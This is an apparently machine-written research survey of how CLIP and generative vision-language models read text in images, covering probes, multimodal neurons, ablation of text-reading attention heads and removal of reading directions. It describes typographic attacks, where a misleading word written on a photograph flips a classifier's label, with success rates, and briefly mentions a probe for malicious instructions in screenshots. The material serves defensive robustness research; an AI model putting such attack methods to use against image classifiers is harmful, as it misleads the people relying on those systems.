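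Suppose a dog probe fitted on typed sentences scores an AUROC of 0.5 on rendered ones. The model may have no dog concept common to both forms, or it may only have failed to read the image. Asking it to transcribe the same image is a check on its reading, but a language model can guess words from their context. When Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) altered texts so that they no longer made sense, DeepSeek-OCR's performance fell from about 90% to 20% (*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*). A model might therefore transcribe "The dog slept by the door" correctly without having made out every word. Isolated words and nonsense strings are a stricter test. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) used both to examine whether CLIP has to understand a word to read it.

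If the model can read the image, a new probe fitted on rendered text can show whether the information is in another direction, layer or position.

A model can read the words in an image correctly and still give a different answer than it gives to the same words typed. Van Sprang and colleagues gave 15 models questions as typed text, as images and as a mixture of the two, and counted how often all three answers agreed. On questions that a model transcribed perfectly, agreement ranged from 6.6% for the weakest model to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini.

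### The few comparisons of activations

The evidence comparing typed and rendered text is mostly behavioural. Nobody seems to have published a test that fits a concept probe on typed sentences and runs it on images of the same sentences. The closest is the test described earlier, in which a probe for malicious instructions failed to transfer from typed text to screenshots, but that probe was poor even on typed input.

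Van Sprang and colleagues compared activations without fitting a probe. They gave open models 1,000 photographs, the label for each photograph as typed text, and the same label rendered as an image. They averaged the activations over each input's tokens, then measured how often the typed label with the highest cosine similarity to a photograph or rendered label was the correct one. It was correct more often for rendered labels than for photographs. Models whose activations matched well across forms also tended to answer more consistently, although this is a correlation in a small set of models.

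Checking for the right partner matters because raw similarity can mislead. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the image tokens of 13 models with noise of the same scale, and four standard measures of image-text similarity barely changed. The high similarity came from the language model's weights, which process both inputs. The noise could not be matched to the right label out of 1,000, so the matching test is much less prone to this problem.

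Rendered text probably also has a modality offset from typed text. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.21 between tokens of the same modality and 0.02 between image and text tokens, before the language model had processed them. A linear probe separated the two modalities perfectly. The images were ordinary pictures with typed captions, but rendered text enters through the same encoder as pictures. The threshold of a typed-text probe may therefore fail on rendered text, as it did on the cat photographs in the two-number model.

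### A word detector would also pass

Even perfect transfer between typed and rendered text would not show that a probe detects the concept, because both versions contain the word and a probe that detects only the word would succeed on both. Testing a probe for dogs on sentences about hot dogs would catch some probes of this kind, since those sentences contain the word "dog" but are not about the animal.

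Another approach is to examine which words a model places close together. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, using 1,481 words and names, plus 80 invented words. They drew each one on 96 photographs. For each photograph, they took the model's output with the word drawn on it and subtracted the output with the lettering scrambled into a textured patch. They averaged these differences to get a direction for each word, and compared the directions with those that separate text models computed from the typed words.

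Shared spelling alone can make two models agree. Words that differ by one letter, such as "torch" and "touch", look alike, and even an untrained network placed them among a word's ten nearest neighbours 33% of the time. It placed a capital among its country's ten nearest only 2% of the time. The two largest DINOv3 models, which learn from images without captions, did so 60% of the time, even though names like "Germany" and "Berlin" have little spelling in common. These two models shared 12% to 14% of their nearest neighbours with the text models, compared with at most 5% for vision models that showed no sign of word meaning and 0.6% by chance.

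A network can place rendered words partly by meaning, but the overlap with typed words is small. In DINOv3's larger version, a word's synonym was among its ten nearest words only 10% of the time, compared with 69% to 74% in the text models. Gjølbye and colleagues can't tell whether DINOv3 learned these relations from the scenes around written words or from words that appear together in the same photograph. In the second case, it would have learned them much as a text model does, from which words occur together.

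## Switching off the text-reading heads of CLIP

CLIP, a network that OpenAI announced in January 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them together on pictures and captions from the internet so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a photograph, a user types candidate labels, such as "an image of a dog" and "an image of a cat", and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. The user can choose any categories without training CLIP further.

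CLIP's image encoder can read text, so CLIP might recognise some objects by the writing on a label or sign. Researchers have found attention heads that carry information about written words to CLIP's output, and they can switch these heads off to test how much its recognition of photographs depends on reading.

### Neurons for a thing and its written name

This work began with single neurons. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked in CLIP for counterparts to the human neuron that responded to Halle Berry. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it most, generated new images to activate it further, and tested it on images of English words. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and images of the word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow",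 "banana" and "lemon".

Like the human neurons, these respond to associated things. A neuron for Donald Trump also responded, though more weakly, to Mike Pence. Most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own and are represented by a combination of neurons. OpenAI's researchers also found no neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken there. A missing neuron is therefore not evidence that the concept is missing, which is a reason to use probes and directions as well.

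### When the word contradicts the object

If the same neurons respond to an object and to its written name, putting the wrong name on an object should mislead the network. When Goh and colleagues wrote "pizza" eight times across a photograph of a chihuahua, the probability of "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5% and that of "pizza" rose to 83.7%. They called this a typographic attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reported that CLIP also classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod.

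Goh and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed, using linear classifiers for the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They wrote a word over 1,000 of the photographs and counted how often the classifier switched to the target category. It switched to "waste container" for 95.4% of the photographs when the word was "trash", to "great white shark" for 62.2% when it was "shark", and to "Siamese cat" for 46.5% when it was "meow".

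This amounts to a transfer test from photographs to rendered text. "Meow" isn't the name of a cat, so the classifier wasn't just detecting the category's name. But the researchers chose these words because they worked, so the success rates are weak evidence about words in general. Some ImageNet photographs also contain writing, and a classifier could have learned from that.

*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* reports a more representative test. Every category name was rendered as an image, and each photograph was matched to the rendered name with the most similar vector, using only the image encoder. The match was right for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs and 15.6% of photographs of places, compared with less than 0.3% for random guessing. When the names were instead given as text to the text encoder, the figures were 56.7% and 37.3%. So the image encoder links rendered names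 to photographs of the things they name, but only weakly.

CLIP can also read words that have no meaning. When given an image of a random string of letters, it picked the matching text from 20,000 options 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words.

A conflict image shows an object with a written word that names something else. In an ordinary photograph of a labelled jar, the label matches the contents, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used. If the photograph shows a dog labelled "pizza", the answer indicates whether the network relied on the animal or the word. Researchers can switch off a component and see which answer becomes more common. They also need photographs without added text for comparison, because a component that carries information about writing may carry other visual information too.

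### Where the word reaches CLIP's output

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, used conflict images to find the attention heads that pass on information about written text. They worked with five sizes of CLIP whose image encoders are transformers. These encoders have a token for each patch of a picture, plus a summary token, called the CLS token, that gathers information from the patches through attention. CLIP's vector for the whole picture comes from this token.

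The researchers printed a wrong category name at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. At every layer they fitted two linear probes on the summary token, one to identify the object and one to identify the printed word. The object probe improved gradually across the layers. The word probe did badly in the early layers, improved abruptly in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in all the models.

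The abrupt rise shows when the word reaches the summary token, but the patch tokens may have encoded it earlier. The rise doesn't show that the summary token encodes the word's meaning, because a probe that has to separate only 100 printed names can do so by their letters.

Both probes generally improved after attention blocks and got worse after feed-forward blocks, so Hufe and colleagues looked for the source of the word among the attention heads.

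### Choosing which heads to remove

They ranked the heads by how much of the summary token's attention went to patches containing text:

score = attention to text patches / attention to all patches

The score excludes attention to the summary token itself, so a head that gives 50% of its attention to that token, 30% to text patches and 20% to other patches scores 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The researchers computed the scores on 10,000 photographs with text added along the bottom. In ViT-B, the smallest model, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The word probe's performance began to rise steeply only after the first of these heads.

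A high score shows where a head attends, but not what it copies. Because the text was always at the bottom, a head that attends to the bottom of every picture would also score well. The researchers therefore used the scores only to decide the order in which to test the heads, as follows:

1. Switch off the highest-scoring untested head, along with any heads already chosen.
2. If accuracy on conflict images does not improve, leave that head on and try the next. Stop after ten failures in a row.
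3. If accuracy on clean images is now at least one point below the original model's, stop without adding the head.
4. Otherwise, add the head to the chosen set and return to the first step.

This is a greedy search. It leaves a head off if that helps at the time and never revisits the choice, so it may miss a pair of heads that would help only if both were off.

The ablation sets a chosen head's output to zero at the summary token but doesn't change its output at the patch tokens. The patch tokens still contain information about the writing, and a later head that remains on can copy it to the summary token.

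Hufe and colleagues also tested the chosen heads without removing them, by forcing each head to give a fixed share of its attention to the summary token and the rest to the patches. As the summary token's share grew, the printed word had less influence on CLIP's answer. This graded effect is good evidence that these heads carry information about the word.

### What CLIP loses and keeps

The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-100 before and after the ablation. It also gives the original models' accuracy on conflict images when the researchers blurred the text instead of switching off heads.

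| Model | Heads removed | Conflict images | Conflict images, text blurred | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 → 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 → 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 → 83.4 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 → 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 → 84.7 |

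The largest accuracy gain on conflict images was 22.06 points, for ViT-G. No model lost a full point on clean images, and none had more than 10.1% of its heads removed. Blurring did better in every case, so its gain roughly indicates how much accuracy there was to recover. Removing the heads recovered between two thirds and nine tenths of that amount.

The models can still read after the ablation, which fits with the remaining errors. Hufe and colleagues tested them on choosing the word shown in a cropped photograph from a list of candidates. Accuracy fell by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model and the length of the list. With the shorter list, ViT-B fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-bigG from 74.8% to 54.5%. Because the ablation only weakens reading, it can't prove that CLIP recognises photographs with no help from writing. But ViT-B lost more than half its accuracy on words and none on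 clean photographs, which would be surprising if it relied much on reading to recognise objects.

The clean-image result is circular because the search stops when accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 pictures falls by a point, so it was unlikely to produce a model that did much worse on them. The researchers ran the search on the dataset's training images, but other pictures from the same 100 categories are not an independent test.

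Datasets not used in the search are more informative. On photographs of food and of aircraft, most changes in accuracy were within one point, but ViT-L lost 1.17 points on food and 1.74 on aircraft. ViT-L identified only 36.4% of the aircraft to begin with, so the second loss was about one in twenty of its correct answers. Aircraft often have lettering on them, so ViT-L may have been reading some of it.

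Some of the "clean" pictures also contain text. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B attended strongly to patches of some ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags there. A small loss of accuracy on such pictures could come from worse reading, worse vision or both.

The gains on conflict images also carried over to handwriting, although the search had used only printed text. Accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points on three datasets made up largely of objects with handwritten notes. Hufe and colleagues then repeated the search for a CLIP model that classifies skin lesions. On a melanoma dataset not used in that search, accuracy with misleading text rose from 62.1% to 81.4%, and accuracy without it hardly changed (84.1% to 84.4%).

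### Finding the heads without labels

Two later methods, both from one team at the University of Virginia, can pick out text-reading heads without category labels and without checking accuracy on clean pictures during the selection.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, try to measure what a head copies as well as where it attends. They draw random directions in the space of a head's output and calculate how much each patch pushes the output along each direction:

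effect of a patch = attention to the patch × (patch's value − average value)

The patch's value is how far the content the head would copy from it points along the direction. Its effect is its share of the attention multiplied by the difference between its value and the attention-weighted average over all tokens. If that average is 1, a patch with 20% of the attention and a value of 3 has an effect of 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4, while one with the same attention and a value of 1 has none. The researchers score each head by comparing the average positive effect of text patches with that of the other patches, and by default select heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's mean. The selection uses 1,280 pictures with added text and takes less than a minute of computing.

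This method raised accuracy on conflict images by up to 36.1 points. It lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 pictures by 0.5 points on average and 0.9 at most.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's other method, which also works without added text. The researchers train a sparse dictionary for each head, which breaks the head's output into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They then take the pictures that activate each feature most and measure how similar they are to each other. The pictures for a feature that detects Siamese cats look alike, while those for a feature that detects lettering may be product labels, plaques and book covers, with little in common except writing. The researchers therefore average the similarity over each head's features and select the heads with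 unusually low averages.

The table gives the average accuracy of five CLIP models in that study. RTA-100 has 1,000 conflict images, and the other two collections of conflict images have fewer than 200 each.

| Heads switched off | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | 2022 sticky notes | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Chosen by greedy search | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
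| Chosen by picture similarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| The same heads, only when unusually active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H on the sticky notes. That collection is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 39.4 to 54.4. On RTA-100, the same model gained 21.8 points.

This selection uses a fixed threshold and doesn't take the model's accuracy into account, so its losses on clean pictures are better evidence than the greedy search's of whether CLIP can recognise objects without the heads that carry writing. Four of the five models lost only 0.3 to 0.8 points, which suggests that they can. ViT-bigG lost 3.3 points, which a one-point stopping rule would have prevented. When the researchers switched off its heads only for pictures that activated them unusually strongly, the loss shrank to 0.4 points. Some of these heads are probably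 also useful for pictures without text.

To check whether the effect depended on which heads they removed, Liu and colleagues also removed random sets of heads. For each model, they drew 20 sets from the same late layers, each as large as the selected set. Removing a random set lowered accuracy on clean pictures by between 3.9 and 11.6 points on average, and also lowered accuracy on conflict images in three of the five models. The late layers evidently matter for photographs, and the text-reading heads are among the parts that matter least. In every model, accuracy on conflict images was higher after removing the selected heads than after removing the best random set, although by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG.

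The heads seem to respond to lettering whether or not it spells a word. When the researchers replaced real words with scrambled letters and ranked the heads again by the effect of text patches, the order hardly changed in ViT-B (rank correlation 0.98) and changed somewhat more in ViT-H (0.79).

### Separating writing from vision in the final vector

*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* removed writing from CLIP's final vector before anyone had located these heads. It trained a matrix that turns the vector's 512 numbers into 256. The training brought photographs closer to their typed labels and to copies of themselves with a word drawn on top, and pushed drawn words away from their typed versions. A penalty kept the matrix close to an orthogonal projection, which drops some directions and leaves distances along the others unchanged. Without this penalty, accuracy on ImageNet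 photographs fell to 12.9%.

The projection removed much more of CLIP's ability to read than switching off heads did. CLIP's accuracy at matching an image of an English word to the same word as text, among about 20,000 words, fell from 76.3% to 1.4%. Its accuracy on 180 photographs of objects with misleading notes rose from 49.4% to 77.2%.

The matrix also reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs by more, from 56.7% to 50.4%, even though its training rewarded it for matching those photographs to their labels. This might mean that reading and vision overlap in the final vector, or that 256 numbers can't hold everything that 512 did. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Still, a vector with almost no usable spelling information gave nearly nine tenths of the original accuracy on photographs.

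The researchers also used CLIP to guide an image generator towards typed words. For "peas", the original vectors produced pictures of both peas and the letters of the word, while the projected vectors produced peas without the letters. The projection therefore removed the word's spelling but kept its link to what peas look like.

### The photograph and the written word

These experiments make it unlikely that CLIP recognises photographs by the writing in them, which would make transfer between typed text and photographs uninteresting. They don't rule out that CLIP names objects internally. OpenAI trained CLIP to place a photograph near its caption, so the encoder could get from fur and ears to something like the name "dog" without using any head that reads letters.

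Switching off the heads reveals less about how CLIP represents written words. With the heads off, the word "pizza" on an image of a chihuahua misleads CLIP less often. This could be because the heads normally deliver the spelling and later layers turn it into the same concept that a photograph of a pizza evokes. Or the word could have its own separate representation, which competes with the chihuahua's when CLIP chooses a label. The neurons that respond to both written words and photographs favour the first explanation, but Goh and colleagues studied them in an older type of image encoder, and nobody seems to have checked what happens to such neurons when the text-reading heads are off.

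A direct test would be to train a dog probe on photographs without writing, then run it on rendered words with the text-reading heads on and then off. If CLIP links the written word to the concept it uses for photographs, the probe should respond to "dog" and "hound" but not to scrambled letters while the heads are on. If that link depends on the heads, switching them off should bring the probe close to chance on rendered words and leave its score on photographs unchanged. None of these studies reports such a test. The closest to the first half is the matching of photographs to rendered names, which succeeded 10.6% of the time, but it was not repeated after removing the spelling.

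The results for CLIP don't show whether switching off text-reading heads would have the same effect in generative vision-language models, which also have such heads. Hufe and colleagues point out that many of these models use the patch tokens as well as the summary token, and the ablation doesn't remove information about the writing from the patch tokens.

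## Removing text-reading directions from models that answer questions about images

In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Jonathan Steinberg and Oren Gal suppressed reading in generative vision-language models by removing directions from the activations at every token position, whereas the CLIP experiments did so only at a summary token. They tested five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: three sizes of Qwen3-VL, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal and InternVL3.5-4B. They wanted to find out which layers reading depends on, and whether a model that can no longer read can still count objects, judge their positions and answer general questions about photographs.

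### From painted-out photographs to a direction

The photographs come from EgoTextVQA, a collection of first-person videos with signs, labels and screens in view. Much of the text is blurred or only partly visible because the cameras are head-mounted, according to *Reinforcing Egocentric Spatial Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). For each photograph, Steinberg and Gal made a copy without the writing. They took the boxes that mark text in the dataset's annotations, enlarged them by 10%, and used an inpainting model to fill them with plausible background. They then ran the vision-language model on both versions and subtracted the activations at each layer:

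difference = activation for the original − activation for the painted-out copy

They did this for 315 photographs and kept others for testing. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the first component. Each later component is the direction at right angles to all earlier ones that captures the most remaining variance. Activations in Qwen3-VL-4B have 2,560 numbers, but the first component at layer 17 accounts for 72.9% of the variance.

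Removing the first component at layer 17 lowered reading accuracy by 32.0 points, while removing the first five there lowered it by 53.6, so the 72.9% figure isn't the first component's share of the model's reading. PCA also normally subtracts the average difference first, which would remove any change that was identical in every pair. The first component may partly measure how much writing a photograph contains.

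The researchers use projection ablation to remove one or more components, projecting out each one. The removal affects the typed question and the model's answer as well as the image tokens, so some of the loss in reading accuracy could come from damage to how the model handles typed words.

Projection also removes more than the writing added. Suppose originals average 13 along the first component and painted-out copies average 10. Subtracting 3 would make an original resemble its copy, but projection sets both to 0, a value the later layers may never normally receive. That alone could make a model fail at other tasks.

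### Which layers reading depends on

The table shows the largest loss of reading accuracy, in percentage points, that Steinberg and Gal found when they removed components at a single layer, with the layer in brackets. They fitted all the components on EgoTextVQA and tested them on that dataset and two others: OCRBench, which includes irregular and artistic lettering, and InfoVQA, which consists of infographics.

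| Model | Layers | Most sensitive layers | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28 | 8–15 and 25–26 | 62.4 (26) | 20.0 (26) | 72.0 (26) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36 | 16–20 | 69.6 (18) | 30.8 (30) | 22.0 (4) |
| Phi-4 | 32 | 3–9 | 44.3 (8) | 4.0 (1) | 18.0 (10) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 36 | 2–3 | 75.3 (2) | 69.0 (2) | 29.0 (17) |

Qwen3-VL-8B was most sensitive at layer 17, where removing five components left its reading accuracy at 42.3%. The same removal left the 4B model's accuracy at about 20%.

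The losses on OCRBench and InfoVQA suggest that the components aren't specific to street signs and product labels. But each reported loss is the largest across many layers, and the layer often changes from one dataset to the next. In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing components did the most harm at layer 30 for OCRBench and at layer 4 for InfoVQA. PCA ran separately at each layer, so these are different directions, and no single one accounts for the results on all three datasets. All the text is in images, so the results show transfer between datasets but not between forms of presentation.

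Steinberg and Gal attribute the differences between models to how images enter them. Phi-4 and InternVL receive all their visual features at the input, while Qwen3-VL also receives some in the first three layers of its language model, a design called DeepStack. Steinberg and Gal suggest that those layers combine the features, so the model can't start reading the text until the middle of the network.

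Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested what the extra features contribute. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B a photograph at the input and, through the later entries, a copy with one object recoloured from red to blue. None of the model's answers about the object's colour changed. When they recoloured the object only at the input, 81 of 124 answers changed. Setting the later entries to zero lowered accuracy on questions about object attributes only from 72.5% to 72.2%. The later entries also contributed little to reading. When the researchers degraded document pages enough to at least halve the model's score, restoring only the later entries recovered at most 3 points.

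In the original DeepStack model, by contrast, 80 of 128 answers followed the later entries. The design therefore doesn't determine what a trained model uses these entries for, which makes it less plausible that they cause Qwen3-VL to read text later. They may still have influenced the layers during training, but Qwen3-VL-2B, which has the same design as the 4B model, lost most at layer 26 of 28, well past the middle. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the design because it covers only three model families, which also differ in their training data and language models.

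### What else the models lose

For each model, Steinberg and Gal reported one removal in their main comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after it.

| Model | Layers changed | Components removed | Counting | General questions | Spatial questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12 | 5 | 90.3 → 95.9 | 66.0 → 60.0 | 78.0 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 17–19 | 5 | 91.4 → 95.7 | 75.0 → 76.0 | 81.5 → 79.5 |
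| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17–19 | 5 | 90.2 → 93.1 | 72.0 → 58.0 | 82.0 → 79.0 |
| Phi-4 | 8 | 3 | 89.2 → 93.5 | 66.0 → 53.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2 | 1 | 78.9 → 69.2 | 64.0 → 42.0 | 69.2 → 25.0 |

The removal worked best on Qwen3-VL-4B, which lost 56.2 points of reading accuracy but only 2 points on spatial questions, and improved on the other kinds of question, in some cases only slightly. Steinberg and Gal conclude that this model reads through a fairly separate mechanism, and speculate that larger models separate their abilities more cleanly. They say the 8B model repeats the pattern, but it lost 14 points on general questions after the same removal. Some questions about real-world photographs may require reading a sign, which would explain part of the loss, but then the 4B model should have lost some accuracy on general questions too.

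In InternVL, spatial accuracy fell to 25.0%, which is chance if each question has four options. When the researchers removed five components from layer 2 instead of one, accuracy fell to 4.0%, below chance for a multiple-choice test. The model had probably stopped producing usable answers, so the result is weak evidence about whether reading and spatial judgement share a mechanism.

Reading seems much easier to separate from other visual abilities in InternVL's late layers than in its early ones. Steinberg and Gal found that removing five components from layers 19 to 22 lowered reading accuracy by 73.2 points, nearly as much as at layer 2, but lowered accuracy on spatial questions by only 3.7 points. This contradicts their conclusion that InternVL can't separate reading from the rest of vision because both pass through its early layers. Whether a removal damages other abilities depends at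 least partly on the layer, so comparing an early layer of InternVL with middle layers of Qwen3-VL exaggerates the effect of architecture.

### How far to trust the gains in counting

The most surprising result is that counting improved. Steinberg and Gal suggest that writing competes with other visual information for room in the activations, and *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) repeats the 6.9-point gain as evidence of competition. That gain came from the best of 14 combinations of layers and components tried on Qwen3-VL-4B. Eight of them improved counting and six made it worse, by as much as 18.5 points. Removing five components from layers 17 to 19 raised accuracy by 4.3 points, but extending the removal to layer 20 caused the 18.5-point loss. The researchers chose the best combinations using the same scores they reported, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

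Accuracy on general questions is similarly unstable. Removing five components at layer 18 alone lowered it from 75% to 62%, but removing components from layers 17 to 19, including the same five at layer 18, raised it to 76%.

The paper also gives two sets of counting results for twelve of the combinations, and they differ for nine. For three components at layers 17 to 20, one set implies a gain of 2.1 points and the other a loss of 3.5. That 5.6-point difference is larger than the 4.3-point gain in the main comparison.

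The tests may also have been small. Every spatial score for Qwen3-VL-4B is a multiple of half a point and every general score is a whole number, as would happen with 200 spatial questions and 100 general ones. The researchers say they used complete datasets, but *Video2Layout* (2025) lists 3,640 questions in EmbSpatial-Bench, the spatial dataset. If there were only 100 general questions, the one-point gain on them was one more correct answer.

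The marking rule could also produce false gains. It accepts an answer if the answer contains the expected text or the expected text contains the answer. A model that counted from one to six in its answer would be marked right whether the true number was four, five or six. If removing the components made the model write longer answers, its score could rise without any improvement in counting. The researchers used a vision-language model as a judge, and it agreed with the rule on 97% of a subset of answers, but a 3% error rate is not far below the size of the gains.

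### Removing heads instead

Steinberg and Gal also looked for text-reading heads in Qwen3-VL-4B. They divided each head's attention to text regions by its attention to the background and switched off the 93 heads with the highest ratios. Reading accuracy fell by 8.2 points and counting accuracy rose by 5.0. When they switched off 93 random heads instead, reading accuracy fell by an average of 2.1 points and counting accuracy by 6.8 over ten draws.

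The gain in counting is more convincing here because the experiment used a random control and a single set of heads. But the selected heads were concentrated in the middle layers, and the random ones may have come from layers that matter more for counting. A fairer control would draw the random heads from the same layers, as the CLIP researchers did. The model's reading declined only modestly, which suggests that most of its reading ability doesn't depend on these heads, or that other heads can replace them.

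The search may have missed some heads because it ranked only 720, or 20 in each of 36 layers. The Qwen Team built Qwen3-VL on its Qwen3 language models, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 32 heads per layer for the 4B version, or 1,152 in total.

Attention to text is only one way to choose heads. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) selected heads by the word they output and found that these heads can also output the names of objects.

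### Words or the texture of lettering

Painting out a sign removes its words, but also dense, high-contrast strokes and sometimes part of the object. The components could represent any of these. As a check, Steinberg and Gal replaced the usual inpainting model with a different one and with simple blurring. The resulting components lowered reading accuracy by 67.8 and 64.2 points respectively, close to the original 69.6. As a second check, they painted out random boxes that contained no text but matched the text boxes in number, area and shape. Components from those pairs lowered reading accuracy by only 0.1 points.

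The random boxes make it unlikely that the effect comes from traces of the painting itself. They are a weaker test of texture, because a random box often covers a wall or a stretch of road, which has far less detail than a line of print. Boxes over leaves or patterned cloth would match text more closely. The researchers could also replace each word with scrambled letters. A direction fitted on those pairs would have to depend on what the letters spell, because the lettering would look much the same in both versions.

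Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, avoided the problem by using pairs of images that differ in a single character, such as a score of 3 in one and 8 in the other. They took what selected attention heads in Qwen2-VL-2B would copy from the changed character in one image and substituted it into the model's run on the other. This shifted the model's preference towards the substituted character by 4.5 units for running text, compared with 0.7 for random heads from the same layers. Since the surrounding texture was identical, the selected heads must carry information about which character is present.

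### Testing a named concept

Counting and spatial questions only indirectly test whether a model still recognises a dog, because the typed question already names the object. If a photograph shows six dogs and little else, a model can count the prominent shapes without recognising them as dogs. It can also often choose between left and right without knowing what the objects are. A model that had lost all its object concepts would probably do badly on these questions, but one that had lost a few might not.

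Huangfu and colleagues came closer to testing this with POPE, a set of questions about whether a particular object is in a picture. They switched off three sets of heads that ranked highly both for reading images and for copying words from typed text. Accuracy fell by 0.56 points with the set of 12 heads, and by 0.22 points with each of the sets of 15 and 6. Switching off random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.11 to 0.21 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Removing the 20 highest-ranked heads for running text had raised the model's transcription error from 0.08 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2-VL-2B can therefore match a typed name to a photograph without relying much on these heads, although the two experiments didn't remove exactly the same ones.

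To test the text-reading directions directly, researchers could show the model photographs without writing and ask it to name the animal, without giving the name in the question, before and after removing the directions. They could also adapt the test proposed for CLIP by fitting a dog probe on photographs in the intact model, then running it on new photographs and rendered words before and after the removal.

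The probe has to read a later layer than the one where the direction is removed. Projecting out a direction r changes a probe's score w·h at the same layer by −(h·r)(w·r). If the probe's weights w are at right angles to r, that score cannot change, even if the removal ruins the model's later computation.

The researchers would need to choose the layers and the number of components on one set of images and report results on another. As controls, they would also need to remove other directions that account for as much of the activation, and check that the model still understands typed sentences about dogs. If the probe fell to chance on rendered words but kept its score on photographs, and the model could still name the animals, its recognition of dogs in photographs would not depend on the directions it uses to read. If both scores fell equally, the controls would help show whether reading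 and recognition share those directions or the removal had damaged the model.

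## Text-reading heads that also name objects

Researchers have also looked for the attention heads that bring words from an image into a generative model's answer. Some choose heads by where the heads attend, and others by what the heads output. These two methods identify different heads. At least some of the heads that output written words can also output the names of pictured objects.

### Heads that attend to the written answer

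*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025) starts from retrieval heads, which copy words from typed text into a model's answer. To find these heads, researchers hide a fact such as "the passkey is 1234" in a long document and ask the model for it. When the model is about to write a token from that fact, a retrieval head attends most to the same token in the document.

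Baek and colleagues drew such documents as sets of 2 to 12 images. They gave a head credit for an answer token if its strongest attention fell on an image patch containing part of the written answer:

score = answer tokens credited to the head / all answer tokens

If the model writes the passkey as four tokens and a head attends to patches of the passkey for three of them, the head scores 0.75. Any patch of the passkey counts, so the head doesn't have to attend to the digit that the model is writing. To count as a text-reading head, a head had to score above 0.1 in at least 120 of 1,200 tests, and its average score also had to be above 0.1.

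The researchers then switched off the 20 highest-scoring heads of each kind, or 20 random heads. The table gives the models' F1 scores on questions about document images (DocVQA) and typed passages (Natural Questions). F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

| Model | Heads switched off | Document images | Typed passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 76.3 | 58.0 |
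| Qwen2-VL-7B | Text-reading | 59.7 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Retrieval | 67.1 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Random | 75.1 | 57.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | None | 39.1 | 58.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | Text-reading | 24.2 | 56.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | Retrieval | 38.2 | 58.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | Random | 38.3 | 57.6 |

In both models, the text-reading heads mattered for images but hardly at all for typed passages. The retrieval heads mattered for both forms in Qwen2-VL-7B. In InternVL2-8B they made no difference on these typed passages, although switching them off lowered the score on a second typed dataset from 35.8 to 25.7.

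Baek and colleagues conclude that text-reading heads and retrieval heads are distinct. They measured the overlap between the two sets with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, and got 0.347 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 for InternVL2-8B. They also scored heads while Qwen2-VL-7B reasoned in writing about text in images. The top ten text-reading heads averaged 0.40 for reading the image and 0.01 for copying typed words. The top ten retrieval heads did both, averaging 0.29 for reading the image and 0.47 for copying typed words.

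The text-reading heads also seem sensitive to the shapes of characters. When the researchers replaced the passkey with a single character, "1" and "i" shared four of their five highest-scoring heads, and "9", "g" and "q" shared three. But all of these tests used text, so they can't show whether the heads do anything with pictures of objects.

### One set of heads or two

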